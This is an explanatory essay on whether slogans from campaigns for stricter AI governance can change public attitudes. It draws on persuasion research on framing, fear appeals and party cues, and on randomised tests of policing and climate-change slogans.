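# Can a campaign slogan change public attitudes toward AI governance? The evidence from research on framing, fear and hope

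## What a campaign slogan is meant to change

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards, oversight bodies and international treaties through which governments steer how companies develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Several campaigns want those rules to be much stricter, and each has condensed its case into a short phrase. Political scientists and psychologists who research persuasion study whether such phrases can change public attitudes, but they have worked mostly on other subjects, such as climate change, health and elections.

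"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is a warning and the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. "It" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. On the book's campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the sentence is followed by an instruction ("Don't build it") and a call for an international treaty banning the development of such systems. The book's promoters also wanted people to see its message in passing. Their *iabied advertisement design competition* (2025) offered $1,000 prizes for artwork they could use on a San Francisco billboard or in the subways of Washington or New York.

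"Pause AI" is both a demand and the name of the organisation that makes it. PauseAI (2024) wants governments to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The slogan is short for a long proposal, which includes a treaty for all UN member states and an agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, with the power to approve or refuse large training runs.

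"Team Human" offers readers an identity by naming a side they can join. The Team Human campaign is fronted by online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them. Visitors to its site, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, can sign a statement calling for a global slowdown through international agreements.

A slogan is a phrase of a few words that a campaign repeats to stand for its cause or demand. The linguist Nelly Tincheva writes in *What's in a Political Slogan?* that scholars have studied advertising slogans closely but political ones much less. Tincheva examined 25 British and American political slogans from the past 70 years and argues that a political slogan evokes a stock story with a handful of parts: a leader, the people led, a problem or its solution, a time and a place. Mentioning one part can be enough to bring the rest to mind. This fits the AI slogans fairly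 well, since the warning supplies the problem, "Pause AI" the solution and "Team Human" the people. But the analysis is qualitative, and it describes how slogans are built without testing whether they persuade anyone.

A frame is broader than a slogan. It is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. A new licence for AI developers can be presented as a safety measure or as a brake on innovation, and someone who cares about both may judge it differently in each case. The same frame can appear in a three-word slogan, a television advertisement or a long article, which is the main reason studies of longer messages are relevant to slogans.

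None of these phrases is a policy. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the US Congress, is an example of a policy proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a licensing regime in which developers need approval before they release an advanced model. A rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and a third, the FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards. Advocates can also ask for general features without naming a bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter urging the Senate to require government-set standards and independent evaluations, and to leave states free to go further. Someone who likes the words "Pause AI" could support all of this, find licensing too weak, or dislike federal regulators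 on principle. Agreement with a slogan is therefore poor evidence of support for any particular rule, and a good study measures support for the rule directly.

### Attitude, salience and action

An attitude is how favourably a person judges something, here usually an AI policy. Researchers measure attitudes with survey questions. For example, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It asked separately whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society. Asking both is useful because a message can make people more worried about AI without making them more supportive of a given law.

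Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. Pollsters often measure it by asking respondents to name or rank the problems facing the country. Action includes signing a petition, donating, calling a legislator, marching, or voting for one candidate over another because of the issue. Many studies measure only what people say they intend to do, which is easier to record but weaker evidence of action.

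A person's attitudes, priorities and actions can change independently. Ruth, an invented baker in Ohio, rates her support for licensing advanced AI at 4 out of 7, ranks AI ninth among national problems, and has never done anything about it. If she passes a billboard with the extinction warning and thinks it over, she might raise her score to 6 but still rank AI ninth and take no action. If the warning is everywhere for a month, AI might climb to second place on her list, but her score could easily stay at 4 because she has also been thinking about what happens if other countries race ahead. The campaign would then have raised the salience of AI without increasing her support for licensing. Or her niece, who follows one of the Team Human creators, might ask her to sign the statement, and Ruth could sign because her niece asked, without changing her opinion or her priorities.

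Experiments have found similar splits among real people. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman 2022) describes Adam Levine and Reuben Kline's experiments on climate change messages. Warnings about health or food shortages raised support for clean energy policies and made people more likely to call climate change a policy priority. In a companion experiment, similar warnings made people *less* likely to take steps such as joining a climate advocacy group. The proposed explanation is that a threat of loss also reminds people how little time and money they have to spare. If that carries over to AI, a frightening slogan could raise support for a campaign's policies but make people less likely to join the campaign.

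Druckman also reports an experiment he ran with Toby Bolsen on attitudes toward carbon nanotubes, a material with uses in energy technology. Some participants read an argument in favour (lower energy costs) and others an argument against (health risks), and the researchers randomly varied whether a scientific finding accompanied the argument. The arguments moved attitudes in the expected direction with or without the finding, but they changed people's stated intention to use the technology only when the finding was included. Facts, which a slogan has little room for, seem to have made people more certain of their attitudes and therefore readier to act.

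Campaigns differ in which of these outcomes they need. Team Human cites a poll in which 68% of voters back a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and argues that governments will not act until they see how much the public cares. On that view, attitudes are already favourable and the campaign needs to make the issue more salient and get people to act, so it collects signatures and postal codes and sends each signature to the signer's representative. Political Dictionary's *Slogan* lists mobilising support and building a shared identity among supporters as functions of a slogan, and a phrase can rally people who already agree without changing opponents' minds.

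The numbers also tend to be smallest for action. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies campaign will schedule its march in Washington only if 100,000 people pledge to come, because its organizers think a small march can send the wrong message. At the end of May 2026 its page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target. We can't tell much about the slogan from that count alone, because a pledge to travel to Washington is a lot to ask and nobody knows how many people would have pledged on the same page under a milder heading.

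### How to read a survey experiment

Finding out whether a slogan changes attitudes requires a comparison. Most of the evidence on persuasion comes from survey experiments, which randomly assign respondents to see different messages. A control group sees something unrelated, or nothing, and answers the same questions. The groups should be alike on average in age, politics, prior views on AI and everything else, so a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the message. Comparing a slogan with no slogan measures its whole effect, while comparing it with another slogan measures only the effect of choosing one wording over the other.

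A before-and-after survey lacks this protection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and afterwards 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But these people had chosen to attend, and their median estimate was already 50% before the talk. Some may also have adjusted their second answer to suit the occasion, and others may have dropped out of the survey because the talk didn't interest them. Without a control group, the effect of the talk can't be separated from these influences.

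Here is how the arithmetic works in a randomised study, with invented numbers. Researchers recruit 2,000 people and show half of them "If anyone builds it, everyone dies". The other half see a slogan about road safety. Everyone then answers whether the government should license advanced AI models. In the control group 600 of 1,000 say yes, and in the slogan group 640 of 1,000 do. The treatment effect is

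64% − 60% = 4 percentage points.

This is an average over the whole group, so it could mean that 4 people in every 100 changed from no to yes, or that 10 did while 6 changed from yes to no.

The 4 points are also an estimate, since a different draw of 2,000 people would have given a slightly different answer. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In the example, the interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 8.3 points, so the data are consistent with no effect and also with an effect of 8 points. Small studies often find no clear effect only because their intervals are this wide. With 4,000 people and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to about 1 to 7 points, and the researchers could be fairly confident that the slogan had some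 effect.

When the answers lie on a scale, researchers report scale points. If the control group averages 4.8 out of 7 and the slogan group 5.0, the effect is 0.2 scale points. Whether that is a lot depends on how widely people differ to begin with, so many papers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of the answers, and call the result *d*. With a standard deviation of 1.6,

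*d* = 0.2 / 1.6 = 0.125.

A common rule of thumb treats a *d* of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A *d* of 0.125 would put the average person in the slogan group at about the 55th percentile of the control group, where the 50th would mean no effect. Researchers can use *d* to compare studies with different scales, but it does not measure whether the change matters politically. A small shift could decide a close referendum but make no difference where a majority already agrees and no politician is listening.

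Prior agreement also limits how large an effect a study can find, which is called a ceiling effect. If 90% of the control group already support licensing, a slogan can raise support by at most 10 percentage points, and someone who already answers 7 on a 7-point scale can't answer higher. When there is a ceiling effect, a weak result may mean that the slogan is poor, or just that few people were left to persuade.

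Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, sample size and method of analysis before they see the data. This helps stop them from reporting only the results that look good by chance. A team that tests 20 useless slogans can expect about one to look effective at the usual 5% threshold, and without a published plan, the team could write a paper about that slogan and leave out the other 19.

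### From paragraphs to slogans

Even a large, careful experiment may have tested something quite unlike a slogan. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a typical design. Participants answered questions about AI, read a briefing packet and then answered again. Four kinds of packet varied the type of AI system and whether the text described it in human terms. The researchers added a fifth, "Doomsday", made up of articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check whether a single reading session could shift views at all. Participants have agreed to read the articles, which give reasons and examples, so an effect found this way probably overstates what seeing a slogan once would do. But a slogan may reach the same person fifty times, sometimes through friends, and a single session can't reproduce that. People who have already seen a slogan outside the study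 may also react less when they see it again in the study.

Each kind of study therefore answers a different part of the question. An experiment that varies only the slogan can isolate its effect, though usually on answers given minutes after a single exposure. Experiments with paragraphs, headlines or articles can show whether a frame moves opinion, but they cannot separate the short phrase from the argument around it. Message tests, in which people pick the most compelling line from a set or turn a dial while they listen, measure what people find persuasive, which is a weak guide to what persuades them. Druckman quotes the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's verdict that such ratings predict relative persuasiveness no better than a coin toss. Opinion polls can establish how many people already agree, and so how many are left for a slogan to persuade, but a single poll cannot show why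 people hold those opinions. The histories of real campaigns include repetition, opponents and actual votes, but also news events, money and famous supporters, whose influence nobody can fully separate from the slogan's. Results from other issues also need care, because effects can differ widely between issues. In research by Ben Tappin that Druckman cites, the effect of a party's endorsement varied across 34 policy questions from 1%, on police body cameras, to 15%, on auditing the Federal Reserve.

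## Theories of how a short message affects opinion

A slogan like "Pause AI" is too short to contain an argument, so if it changes an opinion, it must do so mostly by drawing on what the reader already knows, fears or cares about. Psychologists and political scientists have several theories of how that happens. The theories differ on what effect a warning of extinction would have, and some are supported by much better evidence than others.

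### Two kinds of framing

In one of the best-known experiments on framing, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease outbreak likely to kill 600 people (*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 1981). One group of 152 chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and one that had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 but would otherwise save nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, but otherwise all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although 400 deaths out of 600 is the same outcome as 200 lives saved.

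Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each additional life saved adds a little less value than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Each additional death also adds a little less pain, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600. Changing "saved" to "die" moves the reference point, and most people's preference reverses.

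This is equivalence framing, which means stating the same facts in logically equivalent words. In emphasis framing, a communicator stresses one consideration over another, so the content of the message differs. Druckman (2001) compares the disease problem with an example of emphasis framing, in which people may judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether they hear about free speech or public safety. These two considerations are not logically equivalent.

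Slogans are nearly always emphasis frames. Equivalence framing needs a fact, usually a number, that a writer can state in two equivalent ways, such as "a 10% chance of catastrophe" and "a 90% chance of avoiding one". "Pause AI" and "Team Human" contain no such fact. Campaigners also want their slogan to raise something their opponents would rather leave out, which means changing the content rather than just the wording. Equivalence framing is uncommon even in political research. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman cite a count of 372 political framing experiments, only 10% of which compared equivalent wordings.

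Their own experiments are still relevant to AI because they separate concern about a problem from support for a policy. A representative sample of US adults read about high school achievement, drinking water, marine pollution or access to hospitals. Some read facts about the problem, worded as the share of good outcomes (such as Americans with safe water) or the share of bad ones. Those who read about the bad outcomes were more worried and angrier, and thought the problem more serious and more deserving of government attention. Others read about a policy that would either increase the good outcomes or reduce the bad ones, and the wording did not affect their support for it.

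In *Framing*, the communication scholar Entman (1993) lists four things that a frame can promote: a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. One sentence can promote several of these. The extinction warning gives a problem and its cause, but readers have to work out the moral judgement and the remedy themselves.

Entman considers what a frame omits as important as what it includes. He cites research on US attitudes during the AIDS epidemic, in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Most respondents used whichever consideration the question supplied. He also cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that once nearly everyone uses a framing term such as "affirmative action", a speaker who avoids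 it may lose credibility or confuse people. A campaign slogan would be this hard to avoid only after it became the everyday name for an AI policy.

### Weights, values and what comes to mind

The expectancy-value model makes the idea of emphasis more exact. As Druckman sets it out, a person's attitude toward something is a weighted sum over the considerations they have in mind:

attitude = sum of (value × weight)

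Each value is how good or bad the person thinks the thing is on one consideration, and its weight is how much that consideration matters to them. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose that Ruth, the invented baker from Ohio, is considering a law to license the largest AI systems. She thinks it would be very good for safety (+4), somewhat bad for innovation (−2) and slightly good for jobs (+1). Innovation matters most to her, with a weight of 0.5, while safety has 0.3 and jobs 0.2. Her attitude is

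(4 × 0.3) + (−2 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.2) = 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 0.4.

She then passes a slogan about AI safety every day for a week. Safety now has a weight of 0.5 and innovation 0.3, and her attitude becomes

(4 × 0.5) + (−2 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.2) = 2.0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.6.

Ruth has gone from near indifference to clear support, yet she believes exactly what she believed before about the law's effects.

Persuasion, in the narrower sense that framing researchers use, changes the values. A campaigner could raise Ruth's score from 0.4 to 1.6 without changing her weights by convincing her that licensing would slightly help innovation, which would move that value from −2 to +0.4. This would take evidence and probably time.

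The effect of a safety slogan also depends on how a person rates the law on safety. Ruth's neighbour Carl shares her views on innovation and jobs, but he thinks licensing would hand control of AI to a few careless companies, so he gives the law −3 for safety. His attitude is −1.7 with the first set of weights and −1.9 with the second, so by making safety more important to him, the slogan has moved him slightly further from supporting the law. In this model, a campaign can backfire even if it doesn't annoy or frighten anyone.

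Few real frames work as cleanly as this. In a study of 1,537 participants, *News framing and public opinion* (2012), Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese found that a news frame affected opinion partly by changing how important people thought a belief was, but more by changing what they believed. Slogans contain less information than news stories, so changes in importance may matter relatively more for slogans. But a slogan can contain information too. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue that framing effects are a sensible response to messages that communicate different things. Someone who reads "everyone dies" learns at least that some people think AI could kill everyone, and might reasonably treat this as a small piece of evidence.

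Dennis Chong and Druckman described in 2007 what has to happen before a consideration can affect an opinion. It must first be *available*, meaning that the person has it in memory and understands it. Someone who has never heard how an AI system might escape human control can't give that possibility much weight, and a slogan is too short to explain it. The consideration must also be *accessible*, meaning that it comes to mind when the person forms the opinion. Repetition and familiar symbols make this more likely. Finally, the person may judge whether the consideration is *applicable*, meaning relevant and strong enough to count. A reader may see the extinction warning and think of killer robots, but dismiss the idea as science fiction. People are more likely to judge applicability when they care about the issue or hear competing arguments.

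Emphasis framing has the largest body of political evidence of the theories in this section. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions. Effects on behaviour were negligible, and effects were small in the more realistic studies where frames competed. This is somewhat encouraging for a campaign that wants people to agree with it, but probably not for one that needs them to march.

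### Fear and hope

Explaining opinion through weights and values leaves out how a message makes people feel. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model to explain why some frightening health campaigns work and others fail. In this model, people respond to a fear appeal by making two judgements, one after the other.

People first appraise the threat described in a message, judging how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). Those who find the harm trivial or unlikely ignore the message. Those who find it both serious and likely become afraid, which leads them to an efficacy appraisal, where they judge whether the proposed response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

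When people feel able to deal with a threat, they go into *danger control*, which means they think about the danger and adopt the recommended response. If the threat seems greater than their ability to deal with it, they go into *fear control* and try to get rid of the fear instead. They may avoid the subject, tell themselves the danger isn't real, or resent whoever tried to scare them. Greater fear is therefore useful only while people believe they can do something about its cause.

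Health campaigners can usually offer the people they frighten a simple response, such as not texting while driving. Hayashi, Foreman and colleagues (2019), in *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving*, showed students either a one-minute film of a driver who causes a crash by texting or a car commercial. The analysis included 100 students, mostly about 20 years old. Those who saw the crash had less favourable attitudes toward texting while driving and less intention of doing it.

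No one can stop an AI company alone, so for a political threat the relevant belief is mostly collective efficacy, the belief that a group can carry out the response. The extinction warning seems weakest here. The threat it describes could hardly be more severe, but the word "anyone" implies that stopping one company, or even one country, wouldn't be enough, which makes any response look harder. "Don't build it" adds a response, but only a developer can follow it. An invitation to sign a petition for a treaty would give passers-by something to do, though they would still have to believe that treaties work.

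The model's main prediction has some support. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Mike Allen, found the most behaviour change when strong fear came with high efficacy and the most defensiveness when it came with low efficacy. Later meta-analyses disagree about whether a frightening message without efficacy does harm or is just less effective. Lucy Popova reviewed research on the model in 2012 and found that some of its 12 propositions were untested and the others had mixed results.

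A warning can also produce emotions other than fear, with different consequences. Druckman describes an experiment by Scott Clifford and Jennifer Jerit in which people asked for more information when messages about an infectious disease made them anxious, and for less when the messages disgusted them. He also reviews research that links anger to political action. A reader whom the extinction warning makes angry with AI companies may therefore behave differently from one who is only frightened.

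People feel hope when they think a good outcome is possible but not certain. The psychologist Richard Lazarus described hope as fearing the worst while yearning for something better and believing that it can happen. Amy Chadwick, a communication researcher, applied this kind of account to persuasion. In her theory, a message inspires hope when people judge that an outcome is important, fits their goals, is possible and would make the future better. Hope should then motivate them to work toward that outcome.

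Hope and efficacy overlap, since a remedy that looks workable also gives people reason to think things might turn out well. A warning with a credible remedy can therefore be both a fear appeal and a hope appeal. But a hopeful message about AI might raise hopes for the technology without increasing support for rules. If a slogan about medical breakthroughs led Ruth to give innovation a weight of 0.6 and safety only 0.2, her attitude toward licensing would fall from 0.4 to −0.2. To avoid this, a campaign would have to present the rules as the way to reach the good outcome. Theories of hope have had far fewer political tests than theories of framing or fear, so it is hard to tell how reliably these effects occur.

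### Thoughts of death and the self

Terror management theory deals with a more specific threat, the knowledge that we will die. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed it in the 1980s. According to the theory, people protect themselves from the anxiety this knowledge causes through self-esteem and a cultural worldview, such as a religion or a nation, that gives their lives meaning and will outlast them. It predicts that people reminded of death will first push the thought away. Once death is no longer on their minds, they will defend their worldview more strongly and judge those who offend against it more harshly.

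In a 1989 experiment, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 municipal judges in Arizona to set bail in an invented prostitution case. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set bail at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and argue that most people will dismiss a slogan as stark as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies".

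There are two problems with relying on this theory. One is that its prediction depends on a person's worldview. Someone with great faith in technological progress should become more hostile to AI rules after thinking about death, but someone who believes that humans should never play God might become keener on them. The other is that the evidence is in doubt. In 2022, Richard Klein and colleagues published an attempt to replicate a 1994 experiment, using 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories. In the original, Americans who had thought about death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over a critic of the country. The effect did not appear in the replication, even at laboratories where the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Some defenders of the theory dispute the analysis, and hundreds of earlier studies reported positive results. But if people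 can spend several minutes writing about their own death without showing the effect, a glance at a billboard is unlikely to produce it reliably.

The self-reference effect is much better established, but it is mainly an effect on memory. In experiments from 1977, Timothy Rogers and colleagues found that people remembered a word better after deciding whether it described them than after thinking about its sound or meaning, and many later studies found the same. Trippenbach and colleagues extend the finding from memory to engagement, arguing that people struggle to care about an AI takeover because nothing in their own lives resembles it. This is plausible, and it would favour slogans about jobs or children, although a slogan about "everyone" also includes the reader and the reader's children. The classic experiments didn't test whether people care more about a political issue that they can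 relate to themselves.

### Repetition and group membership

Most of these theories describe how people respond to a message's meaning, but the mere exposure effect requires little attention to meaning. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words and unfamiliar characters up to 25 times each, and found that they judged an item more favourably the more often they had seen it. The effect has held up well in many later experiments, although liking often levels off or declines after many repetitions.

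This suggests that people will come to like a slogan somewhat better as they keep seeing it, but not necessarily the policy it promotes. Zajonc's materials were also mostly neutral, and repetition may increase liking less when people find a phrase unpleasant from the start, as many will find "everyone dies".

People who hear a slogan repeatedly also learn who is using it. In the theories of persuasion that Druckman reviews, people with the motivation and ability to examine a message judge its arguments, while others rely on simple cues such as the speaker's credibility. A slogan contains almost no argument, so people may have to judge it mostly by these cues. A political party is an especially strong cue. When a party endorses a policy, its supporters' opinions move toward the party's position by 3% to 43% of the opinion scale, depending on the study.

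People can also follow such cues because agreeing with their own side protects their standing in the group, even if the side has a poor argument. A message can affect which group they side with. Samara Klar found that Democratic parents became more supportive of spending on social services when a message reminded them that they were Democrats, and less supportive when it reminded them that they were parents. "Team Human" looks like an attempt to remind readers of an identity they all share. However, Klar also found that an identity becomes active mainly when people feel that something threatens it, so the name may depend on fear of AI to work.

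Once an issue becomes partisan, a slogan may do little except remind people which side they support. *Framing Effects* describes a survey experiment during a Swiss referendum on immigration in which voters responded to arguments and party cues by moving closer to the party they already supported, regardless of which side the argument favored. The effect was strongest among voters who knew little about politics and supported the party most closely associated with the issue. If AI becomes partisan in the same way, who chants a slogan could matter more than its wording.

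### What the theories predict for three slogans

The table below applies the theories to three slogans: "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", the same warning followed by "Sign for a treaty to ban it", and an invented hopeful slogan, "Safe AI can save lives". Most of the predictions are inferences, because the theories' creators wrote about other subjects. Equivalence framing has no row because the three slogans differ in content.

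| Theory | Warning alone | Warning with a remedy | Hopeful slogan | Evidence for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis framing | More support for rules among people who think rules make AI safer | Similar, unless people dislike treaties | Depends on whether "safe" or "save lives" comes to mind | Strong for attitudes, weak for behaviour |
| Extended parallel process model | Avoidance or denial among people who believe the warning but feel helpless | More support and action if the remedy looks workable | Little effect, because people see no threat | Fairly good on the value of efficacy, mixed on backfire |
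| Theories of hope | Little motivation, because no good outcome is in view | Some motivation if the treaty makes safety look possible | More motivation if people think the outcome possible but not certain | Few political tests |
| Terror management | People push the thought away, then defend their worldview | Similar, because the reminder of death remains | No defensive reaction | Weak after a large failed replication |
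| Self-reference effect | People forget it unless they connect it with their own lives | Somewhat better, because readers have something to do | Better if readers think of their own health or family | Strong for memory, little on political engagement |
| Mere exposure | With repetition, more liking for the phrase, unless people dislike it from the start | Same | More liking for the phrase | Strong for neutral material, little on policy |
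| Group signals | Depends on who repeats it | Same, but the treaty may also mark a political side | Depends on who repeats it | Strong, with effects that vary widely by issue |

The theories conflict most over the effect of the warning on its own. Emphasis framing predicts that it will increase support for AI rules among most people who think rules make AI safer, whereas the extended parallel process model implies that many frightened people will stop listening. Both could be right about different outcomes. People can tell a pollster that they support licensing with little effort and without any confidence in their own power, so they could come to support a policy more and still avoid the subject in everyday life. An experiment that measured only attitudes would not detect this avoidance.

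Adding a remedy should help a great deal if the problem is helplessness, but hardly at all if the problem is the mention of death. A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by randomly assigning people to see the warning with or without the treaty, then asking how much they think citizens can achieve. People may also disagree with the remedy, which complicates the comparison. Someone who accepts the danger but distrusts international agreements might respond better to the warning alone.

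The mere exposure effect implies that a campaign should repeat the same phrase everywhere for months. But if the phrase is frightening and doesn't offer people a way to avoid the danger, the extended parallel process model implies that each repetition gives them another reason to ignore the message.

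## Randomised tests of slogans and names

Several research teams have randomly varied a slogan or name and compared people's answers. Most of these experiments tested slogans about American policing or names for climate change, and none was about AI. Their results range from a gap of about 20 percentage points between two descriptions of protests over policing to no detectable difference among ten climate terms.

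### Five slogans for one ballot measure

By 2023, several American cities had crisis teams of clinicians to answer some mental health calls that would otherwise go to the police. Advocates elsewhere were considering ballot measures to create similar teams, and were using the slogans "treatment, not trauma", "care, not criminalization" and "care, not cops". *The Wrong Slogan Can Decrease Support For A Ballot Measure*, from the newsletter Notes on Persuasion, describes a trial in which the newsletter and the polling firm Blue Rose Research compared these three slogans with two others, "fully fund public safety" and a line about how the police "can't do it alone".

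Blue Rose collected 12,669 surveys from likely voters nationwide between 17 and 19 June 2023. Respondents read about an invented proposal, Measure A, to create a city crisis team that would work independently of the police department, and said whether they supported it. Some also read a supporter's statement that opened with one of the five slogans, chosen at random. The rest of the statement was always the same explanation that dispatchers would send the unarmed team to mental health calls and that the team could ask for police if necessary.

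In the control group, 68% supported Measure A. The statement that opened with the "can't do it alone" line raised support by 4 percentage points and did best in every subgroup by age, gender, race, ideology and 2020 vote. "Treatment, not trauma" and "fully fund public safety" had the next largest effects, which were almost equal, and "care, not criminalization" had about half their effect. The statement that opened with "Our city needs to fund care, not cops" lowered support by 2.5 points.

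Each of these figures compares people who read a slogan and an explanation with people who read neither. No group read the explanation alone, so we can't tell how much of the 4 points came from the slogan. Support differed by 6.5 points between people who read the best statement and people who read the worst. Both groups got the same explanation, so only the opening words or chance can account for that difference.

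Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 6.5-point gap between the best and worst slogans. If Blue Rose split its respondents evenly between the five slogans, a control group and a group that read an opposing message, each group had about 1,800 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups was roughly 3 points. The gap is well outside that margin, although comparing the highest and lowest of five results tends to exaggerate the difference. The 2.5-point loss for "care, not cops" could still be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the slogan did not help than that it did harm.

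Respondents also took a MaxDiff test, in which they repeatedly picked the more persuasive of two messages. It put the same slogans first and last as the trial did. In the middle, "fully fund public safety" beat "treatment, not trauma" by four points, and "care, not criminalization" finished about level with "treatment, not trauma". A random ordering of the five slogans would match the trial's first and last places only one time in 20. People were therefore fairly good judges of what would persuade, and did better than the coin-toss accuracy O'Keefe found, though this is a single case.

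The opposing message argued that safer streets need more police officers and that dangerous situations call for someone armed. Support was 60% among people who read this message, 8 points below the control group. Its few sentences had twice the effect of the best slogan. Nobody read both sides, so the trial can't show whether a good slogan would have protected support for the measure.

Real voters would also see these slogans under different conditions. Measure A had no campaign behind it, and a yard sign wouldn't include the two-sentence explanation. That explanation probably narrowed the differences, since it assured everyone that police would remain available.

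### "Defund the police": the words or the policy?

"Care, not cops" resembles a much more famous slogan, "Defund the police", which spread through the protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. Most advocates of defunding wanted to move part of the police budget to social services. Polls showed clear majorities against defunding, and some observers blamed the slogan's wording.

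Kyle Peyton, Paige Vaughn and Gregory Huber, who study crime and public opinion, tested the wording that summer and published the results in Good Authority. On 15 June they surveyed about 1,000 US adults and asked each, at random, about "protests against police brutality", "protests by Black Lives Matter" or "protests to defund the police". Support was about 20 percentage points lower for protests to defund the police than for protests against police brutality, which were about as popular as protests by Black Lives Matter. A second survey in July found the same gap. Democrats, independents and Republicans all supported the protests less under the "defund" label, although majorities of Black respondents supported them under every description.

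Twenty points is a very large effect for a few words, but the wording also changed what the question was about. Someone can be appalled by police brutality and still want the police budget to stay as it is, and would therefore answer the two questions differently even if the slogan's tone had no influence. There were many such people, since only about a quarter of respondents in July thought the country spent too much on the police.

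A better test would compare the slogan with a description of its own policy. Vaughn, Peyton and Huber (2022), in *Mass support for proposals to reshape policing depends on the implications*, did this in an October 2020 national survey of 1,137 adults. They randomly showed each person either a slogan, such as "defund the police", or a description of the corresponding policy, such as cutting police budgets and reallocating the money to social services. They made the same comparison for "reform" and "abolish". Respondents then rated their support on a five-point scale.

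People preferred reforming the police to defunding or abolishing them by a wide margin, whether they read slogans or policies. Overall, 66% supported efforts to reform the police, 34% to defund them and 23% to abolish them. If the slogan had been the main problem, people should have liked the policy more when they saw it without the slogan. In their abstract, Vaughn and colleagues conclude that defunding and abolition met opposition "both in terms of slogan and substance". Yale University's summary of the study, *Resistance to "defund" or "abolish" the police rooted in policy proposals* (2022), attributes the opposition more clearly to the policies.

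The rest of the survey mostly supports Yale's reading. Respondents thought only slightly worse of the people behind the unpopular slogans. While 42% believed that most supporters of defunding backed attacks on police, 39% believed the same of supporters of reform. Respondents objected much more to what defunding would do. Given a list of possible responses to emergency calls, including bar fights and heroin overdoses, they most often chose to send only police, and sending no police was the least popular choice. They accepted sending social workers alongside police but not instead of them.

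This may also explain the Blue Rose results. "Can't do it alone" presents the crisis team as an addition to the police, while "care, not cops" presents it as a replacement, even though the measure was the same. "Care, not cops" may have lost support by making people think of a less popular policy.

People disagreed about what "defund the police" meant. Smith, Flick and Michalski (2024), in *To eliminate police or redirect police funds?*, asked 93 people to define the phrase in their own words. About half mentioned redirecting money to other services, and 23% mentioned eliminating the police or all of their funding. On a five-point scale, average support was 2.98 among those who mentioned redirecting money and 1.48 among those who mentioned elimination. The definition may have determined the attitude, or people who already disliked the movement may have given the phrase its most extreme definition.

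To find out, Smith and colleagues randomly gave 494 other people one of the two definitions, in a short text with a recording of about 90 seconds. People told that the slogan meant redirecting funds rated it 0.59 points higher on the five-point scale than those told it meant eliminating the police, a *d* of about 0.4. The definition made no clear difference among strongly conservative participants. The estimate may be somewhat off because the analysis adjusted for a question that participants answered after reading the definition. Even so, support for the same slogan depended on the policy people thought it stood for.

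So the policy caused most of the opposition, and the slogan probably added to it by suggesting a more extreme version of the policy. This fits an experiment by Paulson-Smith and others, cited by Smith and colleagues, in which people were less supportive when they read "defund the police" than when they read about using "some" of a police budget for community policing and social services. "Pause AI" could have the same problem, since someone who doesn't know the campaign could easily think it wants to switch off existing chatbots.

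### Names for climate change

In a 2002 memo, the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised the Bush administration to replace "global warming" with "climate change" because it sounded less frightening. By the end of that decade, conservatives seemed to have decided that "global warming" served them better. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, searched the websites of 26 American think tanks and found more pages with "global warming" than "climate change" on 9 of 12 conservative sites, and the reverse on 10 of 14 liberal ones.

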